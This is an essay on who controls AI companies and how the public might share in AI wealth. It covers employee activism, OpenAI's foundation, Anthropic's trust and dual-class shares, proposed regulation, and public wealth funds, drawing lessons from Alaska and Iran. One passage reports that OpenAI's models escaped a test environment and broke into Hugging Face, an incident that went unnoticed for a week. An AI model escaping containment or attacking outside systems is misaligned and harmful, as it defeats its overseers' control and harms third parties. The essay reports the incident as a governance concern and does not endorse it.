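In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in 2025. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies not to loosen their limits on military use. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

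Staff can also use their leverage against the people who are supposed to oversee a company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and many of them stood to lose money if the crisis stopped a planned share sale. Altman was back four days later, after heavy pressure from investors as well, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

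In July 2026, employees of several rival companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers on the first day. The signers warned that AI able to automate AI research might improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" that progress.

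The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the breach made OpenAI pause its model training.

Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough count in which 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's signed the letter. The signers did not threaten to quit or ask any company to slow down yet. Dario Amodei signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so it was hardly a revolt against management. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who think no company can credibly slow down alone. If they are right, even employees who persuaded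 their own company to slow down would need a government to restrain the others.

Those employees may not keep their leverage for long. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude, its AI model, wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae. Daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers still direct and review the work, so a resignation may hurt the company more than it used to. A resignation would do very little harm if Claude could direct the work too.

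Anthropic has also given its employees a formal say through a special class of shares with votes on certain limited matters, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing. Those votes don't depend on how useful the employees are, although a company with few employees would have few people to cast them.

### What replaced OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Profits beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit, which also controlled the business.

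Investors balked at the nonprofit's control of OpenAI after Altman's brief firing, according to Obsolete, and OpenAI planned to remove it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could block the plan. In October 2025 they accepted a compromise that ended the profit caps but left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control with a 26 percent stake. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, values the stake at close to $200 billion.

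The foundation does better under the new terms than under the old caps on investors' returns if OpenAI is moderately successful, but worse if OpenAI becomes extremely rich.

| Total paid out by OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

OpenAI has promised the foundation more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow the gap. But under the caps, the company would have shared the most wealth if people had lost their wages to AI.

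The foundation has considerable formal powers. It alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them, according to Delaware News (2025). Its safety committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's safety standards. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally requested delays twice and met no resistance.

However, most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks it is hard for them not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". The safety committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody outside knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs.

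Two state governments negotiated these terms, so OpenAI can't drop them as easily as an ordinary promise. But the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) guarantees the foundation's control only while the foundation holds a special class of shares. OpenAI reportedly plans to list on the stock market in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the foundation and its safety committee would keep their powers after that.

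### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic listed in November 2026 with a structure meant to keep investors from taking control. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold one share with 50.1 percent of the general vote, which lets them elect the other three. In its filing, Anthropic warns ordinary shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

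Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that company law pushes directors toward profit because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Yet much of the harm from AI could fall on people who own no stock and never dealt with the company. The trust is meant to make most directors also answer to someone other than stockholders.

It is less clear whom the trustees answer to. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that they choose their own successors and that the agreement governing them is not public. Their main power is to replace directors, and they have no authority over strategy or daily management. Anthropic's original design let large enough majorities of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had never shown the trust could do anything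 stockholders disliked.

The new shares protect the trust from outside investors but not necessarily from insiders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders could also give away nearly all their stock, well beyond the 80 percent they have pledged, without losing their joint vote. That vote ends only when fewer than three of them have remained in the group for 90 days.

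Investors still have influence because Anthropic needs their money. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised about $117 billion but has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year. Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of the company but have no general vote. Suppliers' contracts also limit when Anthropic can draw financing and specify what happens if it misses rent, though Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used these rights to pressure it. Sharma's *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026) suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target.

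Listing also gives outsiders regular financial reports and a better chance to sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, stockholders can sue over that duty only if they own 2 percent of the company or, once it is listed, $2 million worth of shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported before the listing, 2 percent would be $30 billion. But courts usually defer to directors who have no personal stake in a decision, and people who own no shares still can't bring such a case.

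### A promise made before the money arrives

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a more general commitment in 2020, the Windfall Clause. A company would sign a binding contract to give away part of its profits if they ever exceeded some large share of the world's output. Suppose a company promised 20 percent of any profit above 1 percent of world output, or roughly $1.2 trillion a year. If it made $2 trillion in profit, it would owe about $160 billion.

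The promise costs little today because few companies expect to earn that much, and a contract is harder to abandon than a personal pledge. But somebody must have the right to sue if the company doesn't pay, and a company that rich might be able to move profits abroad or bargain for easier terms. Listing on a stock exchange would make its profits easier to check, but would also add shareholders who have a reason to want the clause removed. OpenAI's profit cap was a similar promise, and it lasted six years. Even if the clause worked perfectly, it would give recipients money but no say over what the company did.

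### Companies that ask for rules

Governments can still make AI companies hold back their models. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. But the Trump administration made these decisions with few rules and little transparency, so the public had little way to judge what officials were doing.

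Congress has considered a more formal system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by then. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

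Amodei asked for some of the same things in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor, but he opposed a general pause.

Such requests may be sincere offers to give up power. A company that wants to be careful but fears its rivals won't be can benefit from a rule that binds them all. That fits Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, which is that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. An insincere request would also be risky, since a regulator able to block training could block Anthropic's.

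David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would control the rules meant to restrain them. Large companies can afford lawyers and testing teams that a new competitor can't. The survey of technology entrepreneurs also gives some reason for suspicion, since most of them accepted higher taxes but not regulation.

Anthropic's private lobbying drew further criticism. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill also would not have required evaluators to have a license, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording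 on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

A company can gain an advantage from a law that limits its power. In 2009 Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, supported giving American regulators authority over cigarettes. Its rivals complained that limits on advertising would protect Marlboro's lead, but the law let the government restrict Marlboro too. The best test of a proposal is probably whether someone the company didn't choose could stop the company when stopping would be expensive. Amodei's November plan does much better on this test than the October draft. Anthropic may have changed its position because of the criticism, or it may find it easier to offer concessions in an essay than in a bill.

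Other critics have gone to court instead of waiting for Congress. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. They relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Under those laws, private plaintiffs generally must show they have already lost money or property, which may be hard when the main harm they fear is a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

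## Would public shares in AI wealth keep governments accountable?

The public could also restrain AI companies by owning part of them. In 2026, politicians with very different views and some of the companies proposed ways for ordinary people to share in AI profits. They said much more about how to share the money than about how citizens would control the government that collected it.

### Half the shares or a few percent

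In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales hand over half of their shares as a one-time tax. The shares would go into a public fund worth about $7 trillion, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Seven commissioners would vote the shares and could use them to block company decisions. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. According to the bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year for direct payments and for services such as health care and housing.

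Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per American. Sanders promises a payment of about that size, which would leave almost nothing for the services until the fund grew.

Even $350 billion would be hard to raise. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) explains that the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Other shareholders would receive the same dividends on their half, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total. All the companies in the S&P 500 together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable yet.

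In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) argues that the government can keep its shares and vote them, or sell them for cash, but can't sustainably do both. That is a little too strong, since an owner with half the votes could get cash by pressing for bigger dividends. But Cameron points out that this would slow the growth the fund is supposed to capture. According to Roll Call, the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

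President Trump prefers voluntary deals. In June, when his administration had already made 30 investments in other companies, worth $27 billion, he said he would meet AI companies to discuss giving "pieces" of them to the public. Cameron quotes him as saying "I might" when an interviewer raised AI stakes in October. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, notes that no rule directs the income from the administration's stakes to people harmed by AI.

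In April, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggested a public wealth fund, among ideas it called "early and exploratory". In July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the company might give the government a 5 percent stake, which would probably require an act of Congress. Altman appeared to dispute such reports, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

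In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggested paying for a basic income by taxing AI companies or capital gains if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor. Anthropic's more detailed plan, which has the same title, varies with the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, more people would get investment accounts in their own names, which could hold stakes in AI companies. At 10 percent, the government would expand unemployment insurance. Anthropic reserves basic income and public wealth funds for unprecedented unemployment, and says it is less certain what would work then.

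In Britain, the Labour politician Liam Byrne wants a permanent fund that takes a share of the gains when public money, data or infrastructure helps AI companies. Byrne (2026) reports in *A Piece of the Machine* that another 315 data center projects have applied for grid connections and that some companies face a wait until 2033. A government that can shorten the wait could do so in exchange for shares. So far, the fund is Byrne's suggestion and not government policy.

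Governments could also tax AI use without owning a stake in AI companies. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies bill customers for. At a 10 percent rate, a company would owe 10 cents for every $1 of tokens it sold. The customer's country of residence would collect the tax, so countries with no AI companies would get revenue too. Cloud providers would check the token counts, but people who run models on their own computers would be harder to tax.

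Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses buy to produce other things, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would then presumably pay no tax on that AI, even though robot taxes are meant to remove the tax advantage of replacing people.

Most Americans support public ownership of stock in AI companies, at least when pollsters ask about it directly. Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, reports that 69 percent of adults in a June survey supported moving half of the largest AI companies' stock into a public fund. Support was 64 percent when the question named Sanders, including 48 percent of Republicans, according to the pollster, Verasight. But in another poll that month, which let people choose any number of AI policies from a list, only 40 percent chose a tax on AI companies to fund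 a dividend for everyone, though no other policy did better (Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026)).

### Paying people and taxing some of it back

A fund could share AI wealth widely and still leave the government dependent on rent from a few companies and hardly at all on its citizens' work. The United States would be far from that at first, since $350 billion is only about 7 percent of what the federal government collected in 2025. That would change if the fund grew while wages collapsed.

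Irwin and colleagues see this danger and want governments to pass token taxes before they lose their reasons to look after people. But token tax revenue also comes from AI, so it would not make governments need their people again.

In 2011, Todd Moss, then at the Center for Global Development, proposed a way around the same problem for oil states. The government would pay oil money directly to citizens and then tax part of it back. Suppose a government receives $10,000 per adult from AI and wants to spend $4,000 of it on services. It could keep the $4,000 and pay out $6,000, or it could pay out $10,000 and send each adult a tax bill for $4,000. The budget is the same, but in the second case everyone sees what the government costs.

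The tax experiments in Indonesia and Congo suggest that some people would watch officials more closely as a result. But a government that hands out the money can deduct the tax first, or respond to people who refuse to pay it by cutting their payment the next year. People would still need votes, courts or protests to act on what they noticed.

### Alaska's dividend

No oil state seems to have tried Moss's whole plan, but Alaska has come close. In 1976, a year before its main oil pipeline opened, voters approved a Permanent Fund to save part of the state's oil income. Governor Jay Hammond wanted it to pay residents a dividend, partly so that they would defend the fund from politicians. The state abolished its income tax in 1980 and paid the first dividend in 1982. Schena puts the fund at $91 billion and the dividend at $1,200 for 2026, down from a peak of more than $3,200 in 2022.

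Alaskans did defend their money in 1999, when about 83 percent of voters rejected using some of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget. But in 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022. For residents, this was much like a tax of about $1,000. Unlike an income tax, it took the same amount from a poor child as from an oil executive. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full dividend, so politicians could set it annually.

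In 2018, Mike Dunleavy was elected governor after promising full dividends and repayment of the earlier cuts. The state couldn't afford both this and its existing services. In 2019 he vetoed more than $400 million of other spending, including about 40 percent of the state's support for its university. Opponents began gathering signatures to remove him from office, and he restored some of the money. He won reelection in 2022, weeks after the state paid its record dividend.

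So direct payments did make people more attentive, but mostly to the payments themselves. The backlash over the university shows that they also cared about services, but voters can judge a dividend much faster than a school, which may take years. Dividends and services now compete for the same money, because since 2018 the state has drawn about 5 percent of the fund's value each year to cover both dividends and the general budget. On $91 billion, that would be roughly $6,000 per resident, most of which now goes to the government.

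Alaska's government already relies largely on investment income, as a government with a big AI fund might. It still answers to residents because they can vote its leaders out, and it is part of a country with federal courts and elections.

### Iran's cash transfers

Iran shows what can happen to a dividend without that protection. In December 2010, the government sharply raised the prices of fuel and bread, which it had kept low with oil wealth. In return, it paid nearly everyone 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45. It deposited the first payments in people's bank accounts before the price rise but blocked withdrawals until afterward. The price of rationed gasoline quadrupled, but there were no large riots.

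The government left the payment at 455,000 rials for years while inflation destroyed most of its value, so it never had to announce a cut like Walker's. When it raised gasoline prices again in November 2019, it promised new payments, but protests spread across the country and security forces killed hundreds of people. Iranians could not easily vote for someone who would restore the old payment, because an unelected council decides who may run for president.

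Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, modeled how sharing oil money affects violence. They found that sharing a large part of it can prevent violence, while sharing a small part can trigger it, possibly because a small payment helps poor people organize without giving them much to lose. In their model, payments to individuals prevented conflict best, although giving the money to local governments let people consume more.

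In their model, a government may also promise a payment it later has no reason to make. Some of the payments it would keep making prevent violence by strengthening a repressive regime. A generous AI dividend could likewise co-opt its recipients.

### Who could stop the payments?

The table compares the main American designs with Alaska's fund.

| Design | Who holds the shares | Who votes them | Who could stop the payments | When it starts |
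|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | Federal government | Seven commissioners | Congress, or companies that pay no dividends | 90 days after the bill becomes law |
| Trump's voluntary stakes | Federal government | Officials, if the shares carry votes | The administration, which has not committed to any | When companies agree |
| Anthropic's personal accounts | Individuals | Usually fund managers | Congress could stop deposits, but not easily take back old ones | At about 5% unemployment |
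| Token tax | Existing owners | Existing owners | The government, by spending the revenue on something else | When a legislature passes it |
| Alaska's fund | State | The fund's managers | Legislature and governor, every year | 1976, before most of the oil money |

Personal accounts give people the most protection against a government that changes its mind, because taking property from millions of named owners is harder than cutting next year's payment. But owners who can sell may sell too early. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many quickly sold theirs for very little, which helped a few buyers build large holdings. A ban on selling would prevent this but leave people with only the dividends, which may be small for years.

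Personal accounts also give their owners little control over the companies, since millions of small shareholders rarely act together. Sanders's commissioners could act, but citizens could influence them only through the president and Congress.

Any of these designs would be safest if people won it while governments still depended on them. Anthropic's plan is weakest on this point because it saves public wealth funds for a time when most people might have no work to withhold. The plan would be more reassuring if Congress passed the later measures now, to take effect automatically when unemployment rose.

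### Can an owner also regulate?

A government that owns part of an AI company loses money when it holds the company back. A 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a reason to help it grow (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026). Reports of OpenAI's offer of a 5 percent stake appeared while the White House was deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, warns that a fund may simply protect AI companies from regulation and competition. Sacks opposes government stakes too, partly because of what Democrats might do with them.

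Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, think public ownership could give people a say in how a handful of companies change work and public debate. They cite Volkswagen among several companies whose public owners have limited offshoring. The German state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of Volkswagen's votes. But after the company admitted in 2015 to cheating on emissions tests, the state's premier, who sat on Volkswagen's supervisory board, let the company review a speech he was about to give on the scandal. He said he only wanted to check the facts.

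Taxing companies instead of owning them would not remove the conflict of interest. American states have received billions of dollars a year from tobacco companies since a 1998 legal settlement. In 2003, an Illinois judge told Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before appealing a verdict over its "light" cigarettes. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states, and dozens of state attorneys general asked the court for a smaller bond.

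Governments can reduce the problem by separating the people who manage the shares from the people who write the safety rules, as Norway does with oil. They can also swap AI shares for a broad mix of investments, though they would lose their votes in the AI companies. Sanders's bill does neither. The same seven commissioners would have to protect public safety and keep the fund solvent, and they could not sell the AI shares. They could at least stop a dangerous model. But if they blocked a profitable one, everyone's payment might shrink the next year, and Alaska's experience suggests that voters would notice the smaller payment long before they credited anyone with preventing a disaster.
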